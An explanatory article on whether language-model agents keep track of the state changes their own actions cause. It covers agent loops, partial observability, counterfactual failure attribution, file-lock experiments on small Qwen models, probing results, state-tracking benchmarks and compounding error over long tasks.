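# Do language-model agents track the consequences of their own actions?

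## What it means for an agent to keep track of its own actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by taking actions one after another and reading the results. People use such agents to fix bugs, process orders, move records between systems and release software. On a long task, the agent soon has to work with files it has edited, messages it has sent and jobs it has started. If it loses track of these changes, it can perform every step competently and still leave the work broken.

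Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a Python function from `get_total` to `compute_total`. The function is defined in `orders.py`, and three other files call it: `cart.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py`.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into text. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, stresses that the model cannot open a file or run a command. Separate software, called the harness, does those things for it. Many people call the model and harness together "the agent". Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines the agent more strictly, as the loop in which the model makes decisions, and the harness as the software around that loop that supplies context, tools and a place to run them.

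*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a text from its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this text and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text and sends the text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. In the rename, the agent's first action might be a search for `get_total`, and the observation is a list of the lines where the name occurs. The next action edits `orders.py`, and the observation may be only "file updated".

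The context is the text that the model can read when it chooses an action. Codex includes the conversation so far in every request. The service that receives these requests also lets a program refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use that option, mainly so that each request is self-contained. An earlier action can therefore influence the agent's next step only through the context or through a fresh look at the files. The context has a maximum size, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message, regardless of what the files contain.

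### Trajectory and hidden state

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an actor that changes a world it can see only in part. The world starts in a state $s_0$. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$:

$$s_t \sim T(\cdot \mid s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

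$T$ describes how actions change the world, $\Omega$ describes what the agent gets to see afterwards, and the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", since chance can play a part in both. After $N$ steps there is a trajectory

$$\tau_N = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_N, o_N),$$

the form that Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *RefactorBench*, use for agents that restructure code.

The difficulty is that the trajectory doesn't include the states. A state is the set of facts about the environment that are true now, after everything done so far. For the rename, the state includes the contents of every file, the installed packages and the running processes. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may comprise millions of documents, service settings and system logs, but the agent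 observes only one updated record, a success message or an error. The state can also change without the agent doing anything. If a colleague adds a fourth caller of `get_total`, the agent's list of callers is out of date.

In textbook versions of the model, the agent chooses its action based on the full history, and the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's policy that way. In practice, the language model chooses based on its context, which may be a shortened or rewritten version of that history. The difference matters for assigning blame because the harness, not the language model, usually determines what is dropped.

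*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that because the true state is hidden, an agent can behave competently only if it has a belief about which states are possible and a way to update that belief as observations arrive. Few agents have a separate component for this. In the common ReAct design, which alternates written reasoning with actions, the harness appends each action and observation to the context. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) points out that this leaves the model to infer the current state while it works out what to do. At each step, the model must therefore repeat the work of state tracking, which means working out the current state from the starting point and the events since.

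An agent doesn't need the whole state. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task state" for the part that a long task depends on: the requirements still to satisfy, the actions already completed, the files or other outputs produced, and the facts discovered along the way.

### Five questions

Stop the agent after it has edited `orders.py` and `cart.py`. Before it does anything else, it should be able to answer five questions.

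Part of keeping track is identifying which actions the agent took. In this case, it ran one search and made two edits. The commands are in its context unless compaction has replaced them with something like "started renaming `get_total`", which omits the names of the files it has finished.

The edit tool's reply, "file updated", shows that the tool wrote something to the disk. If `cart.py` calls the function on two lines and the edit changed only one, the reply would have been the same. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) mentions this kind of signal, a success code without the resulting state, among the reasons why agents miss facts that matter to them.

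Two callers now use the old name, but this isn't stated anywhere in the context. The search output lists three callers, which was correct when the search ran, but the agent has since edited one of them. To get the right answer, the agent has to start from the old list and remove any callers it has since updated.

*What does that require of my next step?* The program is now broken because `invoice.py` and `report.py` call a function that no longer exists. The agent should fix one of these files next. It should not release the program yet, and any new code must use `compute_total`.

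The agent has to predict what its next action will change, because the history can't show a state that does not exist yet. For example, the agent could replace the text `get_total` throughout the project with a single command. If the project also contains an unrelated function called `get_total_weight`, the command will rename that too. When files are under version control, a mistake like this takes a few minutes to undo, but a payment or an email may be impossible to reverse.

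An agent can do each single step well and still fail to use these answers. Suppose the user also asked for a new file, `export.py`, that prints order totals. The agent edits `orders.py` and `cart.py` correctly, then writes a well-structured `export.py` that calls `get_total`. Someone who reviewed the new file alone would find nothing wrong with it. We can call this pattern "shallow integration", meaning that the agent carries out the steps competently but the effects of earlier steps do not shape the later ones. The phrase is a description, not an established term in the literature, and it implies no theory of what goes on inside the model. It fits the view of Ma and colleagues that long tasks are difficult because the agent must keep many interdependent actions coherent, not because any individual step is hard.

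### Three causes that look alike from outside

The next morning the company's invoices fail to print because some code still calls `get_total`. At least three different sequences of events could have led to this failure.

The information may have been missing from the context. Perhaps the search tool displayed only its first two hits, and `invoice.py` came third. Jiang and colleagues call a failure "incomplete" when the agent makes a change that depends on a fact that never entered its context. Missing information doesn't always excuse the model. If the harness silently cut the listing, the harness is mostly at fault. If a second search would have revealed `invoice.py` and the agent never ran one, the agent failed to look, which is a separate weakness that a longer context would not fix.

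The agent may also have had the information and not used it. For example, the listing named `invoice.py`, but the agent announced that the rename was complete without changing the file. Jiang and colleagues call this "overlooked", meaning that the agent's action contradicts something already in its context. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a slightly wider category, "context miss", which also covers an agent that says a fact is unavailable when it is there to read. Strictly, only this cause should be called shallow integration, because in the other cases the agent had no answer to integrate.

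The remaining possibility is that no observation could have supplied the fact. Imagine that the failing code belongs to another team, in a repository that the agent's tools cannot reach. A world with that hidden caller and a world without it produce identical search results, identical file contents and identical test runs. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gives this situation a precise form for requests that change something on a remote service. Take two hidden outcomes, $s$ and $s'$, and a response $o$ that the agent receives. Li calls the outcomes observation-equivalent when they make that response equally likely,

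$$P(o \mid s) = P(o \mid s'),$$

and when anything the agent looks up, until the effect of its request becomes visible, comes back the same in both cases. His standard case is a request that times out. The service may never have received it, or may have carried it out and lost the reply, or may be about to carry it out. A timeout looks the same in all of these cases.

An agent that chooses based on its observations cannot choose differently in two situations that give it the same observations, however capable the model is. Li notes that it can gather more evidence, for example by waiting or asking a person, or pick an action that is safe in every situation it cannot rule out. In the rename, the agent could safely leave a function called `get_total` in `orders.py` that only calls `compute_total`. A hidden caller would keep working, and if there is none, the extra lines do no harm.

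### Experiments that tell the causes apart

From the transcript of the failed run, a reader can check whether the line about `invoice.py` was in the context when the agent declared itself finished, and so whether the agent lacked the information or had it and did not use it. But the transcript does not show why the agent passed over the line. A long error message that had just arrived may have distracted it, or it might have skipped the file anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge who labels a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

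They ask for an experiment instead of the label. The experimenter stops the run at the moment of interest, restores the environment to its state at that point, changes only the part of the agent's visible history that is supposed to explain its behavior, and lets the same agent continue. In the rename case, the experimenter deletes only the error message and checks whether the agent now turns to `invoice.py`. Model output is partly random, so a single continuation of each version is weak evidence.

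The method requires an environment that the experimenter can fully restore. If a simulated tool fails at random, the experimenter must restore the position of the random-number generator as well as the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how faithfully a restored run matches the original. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a strict version for environments without randomness. The software re-executes every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original. It then substitutes one different action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also replays the agent's original action at the same point, because some failed runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

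Editing an agent's history without changing its environment can make the two inconsistent. Suppose the agent garbled `report.py`, and the experimenter shows it a history in which the edit went well. The file on disk is still garbled, so the agent continues from a combination that no real run would produce. Such a test can isolate the effect of what the agent reads while the environment stays the same. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the experimenter has to restart from a point before it or repair both the history and the file.

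*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a complementary design, pairing tasks that have the same request and tools but differ in one fact about the world, which makes the requested operation permitted in one task and forbidden in the other. An agent that always goes ahead or always refuses therefore fails one task in each pair. The benchmark removes chosen facts from the ordinary tool replies and, in one condition, adds an audit tool that returns them to any agent that asks. This condition separates failure to seek the evidence, when an agent never asks, from failure to use it, when an agent asks and then does the wrong thing.

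Scoring should account for facts the agent could not have obtained. Every agent looks worse than it is when compared with an ideal player who sees the whole hidden state, because the shortfall combines what the agent could not know with what it knew and neglected. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) therefore requires a reference player that lacks exactly the information the agent lacks.

### Knowing a state and using it

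Suppose an experimenter pauses the rename halfway and asks the model whether `invoice.py` still calls `get_total`, and the model correctly answers that it does. This answer doesn't establish that the agent is keeping track of the state and will act on it.

The question is part of the problem because it names `invoice.py`, which directs the model to the one fact that matters. When the agent picks its next command, nobody names the file. The answer and the command come from separate runs of the model on different texts, so they may draw on different parts of the history. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this by taking one fixed history of a small file system, appending either a question about whether a file is locked or the opening of a command, and examining what each output depends on. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact off a model's internal activity,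 raise the same problem. A successful probe shows that the fact can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it to choose an action.

A correct action also doesn't prove that the agent tracked the state. An agent that works mechanically down the search listing will reach `invoice.py` without keeping track of what is already done. It will behave like an agent that tracks the state until something unexpected happens, such as a colleague fixing the file first.

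A test of use has to look at how the action varies. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, requires two things together: the action should change when the decisive fact changes, and it should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. His score subtracts one rate from the other,

$$B = P(\text{correct new action} \mid \text{decisive fact changed}) - P(\text{action changed} \mid \text{irrelevant detail changed}),$$

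so an agent that reacts to everything gains no more than an agent that reacts to nothing. The score concerns behaviour under the experimenter's changes, and Jia makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, go further and put a number on each kind of loss. They estimate a belief $q(s)$, the probability that the agent assigns to each possible state, and a value $g$ for the state $T(s,a)$ to which an action $a$ leads. The expected loss from the chosen action then splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

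$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_q[g(T(s,a))]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_q[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[g(T(s,a'))]$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is what the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. $I$ is what it would gain over that best action if it knew the state for certain. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that `invoice.py` still needs the edit, and that a finished rename is worth 1, a broken program 0, and a needless but harmless edit 0.8. Opening the file to edit it has an expected value of 0.98, and declaring the work finished has an expected value of 0.10. If the agent declares the work finished, $R$ is 0.88 and $I$ is only 0.02, so nearly all of the loss comes from acting against its own belief. In practice, Okcu and colleagues have to infer the beliefs from the model's internal activity and the values from its past choices,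 and errors in either estimate carry over into $R$.

Even a large $R$ does not show why the agent failed to act on its beliefs. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) distinguishes several possible causes: the agent may fail to combine facts that it holds individually, an irrelevant cue may determine its choice, or it may pick the wrong intermediate goal. In the rename, the agent might never combine the list of three callers with its record of having edited one. It might take a green "tests passed" line from before the first edit as a sign that the work is done. Or it might start on the documentation while two files are still broken.

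## Working out the current state from past actions

Halfway through the rename, the agent had to work out which callers of `get_total` remained by subtracting its own edits from an old search result. This skill is hard to measure in a real repository, because an agent that gets the answer wrong may never have seen the evidence. Mouseli and Moayedi built a much smaller world to measure it, where the text in the agent's context always determines the right answer and a short program can compute it at every step.

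### A file system that hides results

The file system contains three log files, `alpha.log`, `beta.log` and `gamma.log`, and a report, `report.txt`. Each file is in one of two directories, `/logs` or `/archive`, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns, with one command per turn. It must move every unlocked log file into `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and finish with `report.txt` locked. `ls` lists the files in a directory but doesn't show whether they are locked. `stat` shows whether a single file is locked, but it uses up a turn.

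At the start, the agent sees a list of all four locks. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file (it locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one). An announcement names the file but omits the new value. The agent can still work out a file's current lock by taking the last value that appeared in the context and reversing it if the file has been toggled an odd number of times since then.

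In one of the printed episodes, the agent starts in `/archive`, with `alpha.log` unlocked and already archived and the other three files locked.

| Turn | Command | What the agent sees | `beta.log` | `gamma.log` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cd /logs` | now in `/logs` | locked | locked |
| 2 | `ls` | `beta.log`, `gamma.log`; job toggled `gamma.log` | locked | unlocked |
| 3 | `stat gamma.log` | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
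| 4 | `mv gamma.log` | moved; job toggled `beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | `stat beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | `mv beta.log` | moved; job toggled `beta.log` | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | `stat beta.log` | locked | locked | unlocked |
| 8 | `done` | | locked | unlocked |

The last two columns come from counting toggles and do not appear in the agent's context. The agent completed the task but used three turns on unnecessary checks. At turn 3 it could have moved `gamma.log` without checking, since the file started locked and the job had toggled it once. The same goes for `beta.log` at turn 5, and the check at turn 7 was on a file already in the archive. The experimenters had switched reasoning off in this episode, so the model could not write out a count of the toggles before acting.

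### Reasoning written now and reasoning kept from before

Reasoning could help such an agent in two ways. The model can work out the state of the locks as it writes the reasoning, just before it acts. If the reasoning stays in the context, the model can also use it as notes on later turns. Mouseli and Moayedi separated these two effects using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, open models with roughly 8 and 9 billion parameters that can run with reasoning on or off.

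With reasoning on, the model writes its thoughts, then a short reply that ends in a command. With reasoning off, it writes only the command. The experimenters kept every earlier observation and command in all conditions. In some conditions they also kept the visible replies, and in others they kept both the replies and the reasoning. An agent that moved a locked file therefore still had the evidence that the file was locked.

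Their main measure is the violation rate,

$$V = \frac{\text{attempts to move or delete a locked file}}{\text{attempts to move or delete any file still in /logs}}.$$

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning, commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning, commands and replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
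| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, nearly all of the improvement comes from reasoning at the current turn. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on cuts violations by 20.9 percentage points, even though the harness deletes the text before the next turn. Keeping the text cuts them by another 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Writing the reasoning also has a larger effect than keeping it for Qwen3.5-9B, but the estimate is less precise. The effect of keeping reasoning could be as much as 44 per cent of the effect of writing it, compared with at most 7.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

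Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75 per cent of episodes with reasoning and 44 per cent without, so the reasoning agents' low rates of rule-breaking were not due to leaving files alone. The other agents' failures were not due to a lack of checking either, since Qwen3-8B used `stat` about three times per episode without reasoning and about one and a half times with it. Smaller and larger Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, also broke the rule less often when they reasoned.

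Keeping earlier reasoning does help in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven toggles, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent, while keeping only the visible replies made no difference. It also helps an agent that cannot reason at the current turn. In a separate test on 400 saved decisions per model, Qwen3.5-9B without current reasoning made 9.75 violations per 100 decisions when given only its old commands, and 1.25 when also given its old reasoning. Part of that gain came from caution, as the model made 24 safe moves of log files with its old reasoning available, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh from only its old commands.

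An agent that reasons also does more computation, so the extra computation might explain the improvement, whatever the content of the reasoning. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text just before the command. (The rates on these prompts are not comparable with those in the table.) Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49 per cent of its attempts with no reasoning, 47 per cent with a row of dots as long as its reasoning, and 6 per cent with its own reasoning. Fluent reasoning that the model had written for a different episode did not lower the rate either, so the reasoning has to be about the current episode to help. The dots do not fully match the computation involved in reasoning, though, because a model that writes real reasoning can build each sentence on the last.

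### Notes that have gone stale

Later events can make an agent's notes wrong. To measure how agents handle this, Mouseli and Moayedi searched their episodes for moments when the agent's latest note about a file, such as "beta.log is unlocked", was correct and nothing had changed or checked the file since. They continued each history in two versions. One adds an announcement that the job has toggled the file, which makes the note stale, while the other has no such announcement, so the note remains correct.

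They used 150 moments per model. In half of them the toggle locks the file, so the agent should stop moving it, and in the other half the toggle unlocks the file, so the agent should start. Their score, update sensitivity, is the average change in the right direction. Write $m_i = 1$ if the agent tries to move the file at moment $i$ and $0$ if it does not, and let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ for an unlocking toggle and $-1$ for a locking one. Then

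$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\left(m_i^{\text{toggle}} - m_i^{\text{no toggle}}\right).$$

An agent that ignores the announcement scores 0. One that always moves unlocked files and never moves locked ones scores 1.

With its notes in view but without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B barely reacted to the toggles. A locking toggle reduced its moves from 36 to 31 of 75, and an unlocking toggle raised them from 3 to 9 of 75, which gives $U = (5 + 6)/150 = 0.07$. With current reasoning, the locking toggle reduced its moves from 52 to 21 and the unlocking toggle raised them from 0 to 19, so $U = 0.33$. Current reasoning raised $U$ for Qwen3.5-9B from 0.11 to 0.31.

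Stale notes can be worse than no notes. When the toggle had just locked the file and Qwen3-8B did not reason, keeping its notes raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31 of 75, but Qwen3.5-9B made 20 unsafe moves without notes and 17 with them. Correct notes helped both models. When a note correctly recorded that the file was locked, unsafe moves fell from 19 to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Outdated conclusions that an agent stores outside its context can cause a similar problem. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that 90.7 per cent of answers were correct when a stored fact was corrected but an outdated conclusion drawn from it remained, compared with 99.6 per cent when the conclusion was removed.

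Reasoning did not fully solve the problem. Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases with reasoning enabled and its notes available. In all 21, the job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the job had toggled the file "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. It seems to have lost count of two events described in almost identical words.

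Mouseli and Moayedi tested that explanation by labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", and adding a sentence to the instructions to say that each line was a separate event. The labels gave no lock values. They cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75, but had no clear effect when the model did not reason. (The unlabelled version gave 21 unsafe moves in the earlier run; the count differs here because long outputs vary from run to run.) The harness can easily supply such labels, so part of this weakness can be fixed without a better model. The experimenters added most of the announcements in these tests to saved histories, rather than observing them in a live run.

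### Knowing a lock and acting on it

An agent that moves a locked file may have lost track of the lock, or it may have had the right value and not used it. The second explanation fits most of the failures of Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The model broke the rule against moving locked files 112 times on log files. In 106 of those cases, the last lock value in the context was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the model did not need to work out the current state. Yet it broke the rule only after the first toggle of an episode. The toggles may have disrupted its use of facts that had not changed, but Mouseli and Moayedi did not test this.

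They also asked the models whether a file was locked. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model leans more towards "locked" for a randomly chosen locked file than for a randomly chosen unlocked one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the lock had not been toggled since its value was last visible, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 without any reasoning. Yet it still issued commands that ignored locks it would have identified correctly if asked.

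Toggles also make answers worse. When an odd number of toggles had followed the last visible value, the same model scored 0.28, well below guessing, because it favoured the outdated value. Reasoning raised its score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 when the last visible value was outdated, with or without reasoning.

Tracking does not seem to be the only difficulty, because a correct list of the locks did not eliminate violations. When the experimenters placed an accurate table of every file's lock and location directly before the command, violations per attempt fell from 49 to 32 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 40 to 16 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. These rates were still far above the 6 and 4 per cent that the models reached with their own reasoning. With the table, Qwen3-8B's uses of `stat` over the 400 prompts fell from 155 to 18, while its move commands rose from 79 to 148. Its total number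 of violations rose from 21 to 32.

Swapping the reasoning shows most clearly what the action depends on. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differ only in whether one file starts out locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between them. With reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. With the same reasoning in the history where the file was unlocked, it tried in 45. So the model followed the reasoning it was given even when the history contradicted it.

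In a harder set of 122 pairs, the job toggles the file's lock once after the opening list, so the agent has to update what it read. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B got this backwards. It tried to move the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in only 4. With its own reasoning the counts were 4 and 37, and with swapped reasoning they were 39 and 4. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303, but moves of the unlocked file barely changed, from 13 to 12, so the model became safer without getting better at finding the files it was supposed to move.

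Another version of the experiment changed only the lock words in the finished reasoning, swapping "locked" and "unlocked". This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. In one edited text, `alpha.log` now appeared as unlocked, but the model's conclusion a few lines later still said not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The command depends more on the plan the model has written than on the fact the plan was based on. This suggests that these agents used the reasoning both to update the lock states and to decide which command the rules allowed, whereas a state table only updates the lock states.

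Evidence from inside the models supports the gap between reporting the current state and using it. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of a model's internal activity from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. In the middle layers, the activity that affected the answer about the lock was mostly at the words of the question, while the activity that affected the command was mostly elsewhere in the history, so the two outputs draw on different parts of the text.

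Probe results were even easier to misread. A probe could detect the lock from Qwen3-8B's activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the later layers, but the model hardly used the signal it detected. Changing the activations only along the direction the probe had learned reproduced at most 2 per cent of the effect on the model's answer, while changing them along the average difference between locked and unlocked runs reproduced nearly all of it.

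### How transformers handle change internally

The idea that a language model keeps an updated representation of the world comes from probing studies published from 2021 to 2023. Some of these studies read board positions from the internal activity of models trained only on lists of game moves. Newer work suggests that the process is less orderly for ordinary language.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced in 2023. The model reads which objects are in each of seven boxes, then a series of changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and must then complete "Box 1 contains the". If the model keeps track of what is in every box as it reads, a probe at the end of the text should recover the location of every object. In CodeLlama-13B, an older model for code, such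 probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects the text mentioned. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box being asked about were right close to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model waits until it reads which box matters and then gathers the relevant facts in parallel. They also looked for step-by-step updating across the model's layers. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), if a model applies $T$ changes one layer at a time, a probe at layer $l$ should label a fraction $l/T$ of the states correctly. The models Tang and colleagues studied did not show this pattern, but small models that earlier researchers had trained specifically on reordering tasks did. The model handles removal especially crudely, marking the removed object with a tag that suppresses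 it everywhere, not just in the box it left. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict new kinds of error, which the models then made.

These models are older, are not agents, and answered without reasoning first. If the finding also holds for current agents, it would help explain why a model can succeed on a question about a file but fail on a command, since only the question specifies which file to gather facts about.

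There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations that depend on one another it can do in a row before it writes something. Once it writes an intermediate result, that result becomes input, and the model can run it through all the layers again. Theorists proved in 2024 that this extends the range of problems a transformer can solve. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

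*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) shows how small transformers benefit from learning to write down every intermediate state. The models used almost the same internal circuit at each step. This reduced a long problem to a short one repeated many times, in which the model read the last state and the next change, then wrote the new state.

The serial limit cannot fully explain the file-lock results, however. Eight turns contain only three toggles, and reversing a value once or twice should not take more than Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. The model's failures without reasoning more likely come from its training than from its architecture.

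### The same difficulty in frontier models

The two Qwen models are small and come from one developer, and their toy file system never removes or summarises old observations. In tests from autumn 2026, much stronger models handled some kinds of change well but still failed at others when the history was long.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state changes by the work needed to track them and introduces StateBench, a benchmark with four levels.

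| Kind of change | Example | How to find the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | look it up |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | look up the latest assignment |
| Updated from itself | `x = x + 5` | combine every update since the last fixed value |
| Copied or swapped | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | follow values from variable to variable |

Toggling a lock belongs on the third level because it amounts to adding 1 and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. The answer is already somewhere in the text on the first two levels, but the model has to compute it on the other two. The theory in the same paper is consistent with this, since the problems on which researchers expect transformers to handle ever longer inputs exclude even some second-level tasks.

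Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At the benchmark's typical density, that is several hundred to a few thousand changes. Few engineering tasks change one value that often, so these models would not necessarily fail the file-lock task. But the sensitive kind of tracking does occur in ordinary programs. Among short Python functions from an existing test set, the researchers found a large group in which changing a value at almost any step could alter the final result.

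*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested tracking separately from recall, which is finding a fact stated in the text. It gave 30 models tasks such as following balls under swapped cups, counting coins in piles, and reproducing a few lines of code as they stood after a long series of real commits. The strongest models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer releases have since overtaken. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the strongest models were close to perfect on recall, but on the cups, the coins and a simulated market they were often no better than simple guesses such as repeating the starting position.

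The decline starts much earlier than that. At 8,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8's combined score on the six tracking tasks was 2.04 standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths. At 128,000 tokens, it was 0.82 above. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28 over the same range. In the coin task, raising the share of swaps from 10 to 90 per cent cut some models' scores by as much as half on the shorter inputs, which is consistent with swaps being harder than additions.

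In tests on open models that reason before answering, raising the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes improved the scores, but raising it to 32,000 helped little more. Yen and colleagues found that many models worked through every swap one by one until they ran out of tokens. The researchers had also told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code. An agent with a terminal could write a ten-line script to count the coins, or open the file to see its current lines, so these scores measure the models' unaided ability, not the best an agent can do.

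The results for those models show where the remedy from the file-lock task becomes laborious. An agent that works out the state afresh at every step has to go back over every change since the last reliable value, which is easy with three toggles but takes far more work with a thousand. Once the sequence is long enough, carrying the latest result forward must become the better method.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model can carry values forward through a long series of tool calls. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a short fingerprint, in 196 tool calls. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model must pass four large numbers correctly from each round to the next. If each call were correct 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 14 per cent of runs would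 succeed.

On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint (62 per cent) got it exactly right. Under the same assumption, that success rate requires about 99.75 per cent accuracy per call. Another 71 runs on those servers never produced a fingerprint, but some of them were development runs that the researchers had cut short, so the true rate for a fair attempt lies between 20 and 62 per cent. Even the lower figure shows that a model of moderate size can carry exact values through almost two hundred dependent steps.

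The model's success depended most on access to its own earlier reasoning and collapsed without it. Mouseli and Moayedi found that earlier reasoning added little, although their results already pointed in the same direction. Their episodes lasted sixteen turns, and the MD5 task is twelve times as long. The format also plays a part. When Pai and Xian moved the same reasoning, word for word, from its special channel into the ordinary reply, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. If the reasoning served only as a store of facts, it should work equally well in either place. The model may depend on finding its reasoning where it appeared in training. If so, a harness that strips or relocates the text can cause a failure that looks like poor tracking. The experiment used a single model and a changing set of runs, so it cannot establish how much of the effect comes from memory and how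 much from format.

The failed runs usually first went wrong at the end of a round, when one of the four numbers moves to the front and the others shift along. The frontier models' accuracy in StateBench also fell to chance level on this kind of change, in which values are copied or swapped.

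## How an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later steps

The success estimate for the MD5 task treated tool calls as independent, so it didn't account for the effects of earlier mistakes. After a mistake, the agent has to continue from a context, and often a set of files, that contains the error.

### A simple model of compounding error

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$. The chance that it gets $t$ steps in a row right is $p^t$. Setting this equal to a target probability $s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

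$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps. For a 90 per cent chance of completing the task, the lengths are about 10 and 105 steps. When $p$ is close to 1, $H_{0.5}$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task length about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that a gain that looks negligible on a test of single steps can matter a great deal on long tasks.

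The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant whatever has happened so far, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Real agents can do better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the segments when it did each one separately. At that rate, the formula predicts about 35 per cent success over twenty segments in a row, but GPT-5.5 succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since the benchmark doesn't recheck everything from the earlier segments. The other likely reason is that a model that completes the start of a workflow tends to complete the rest.

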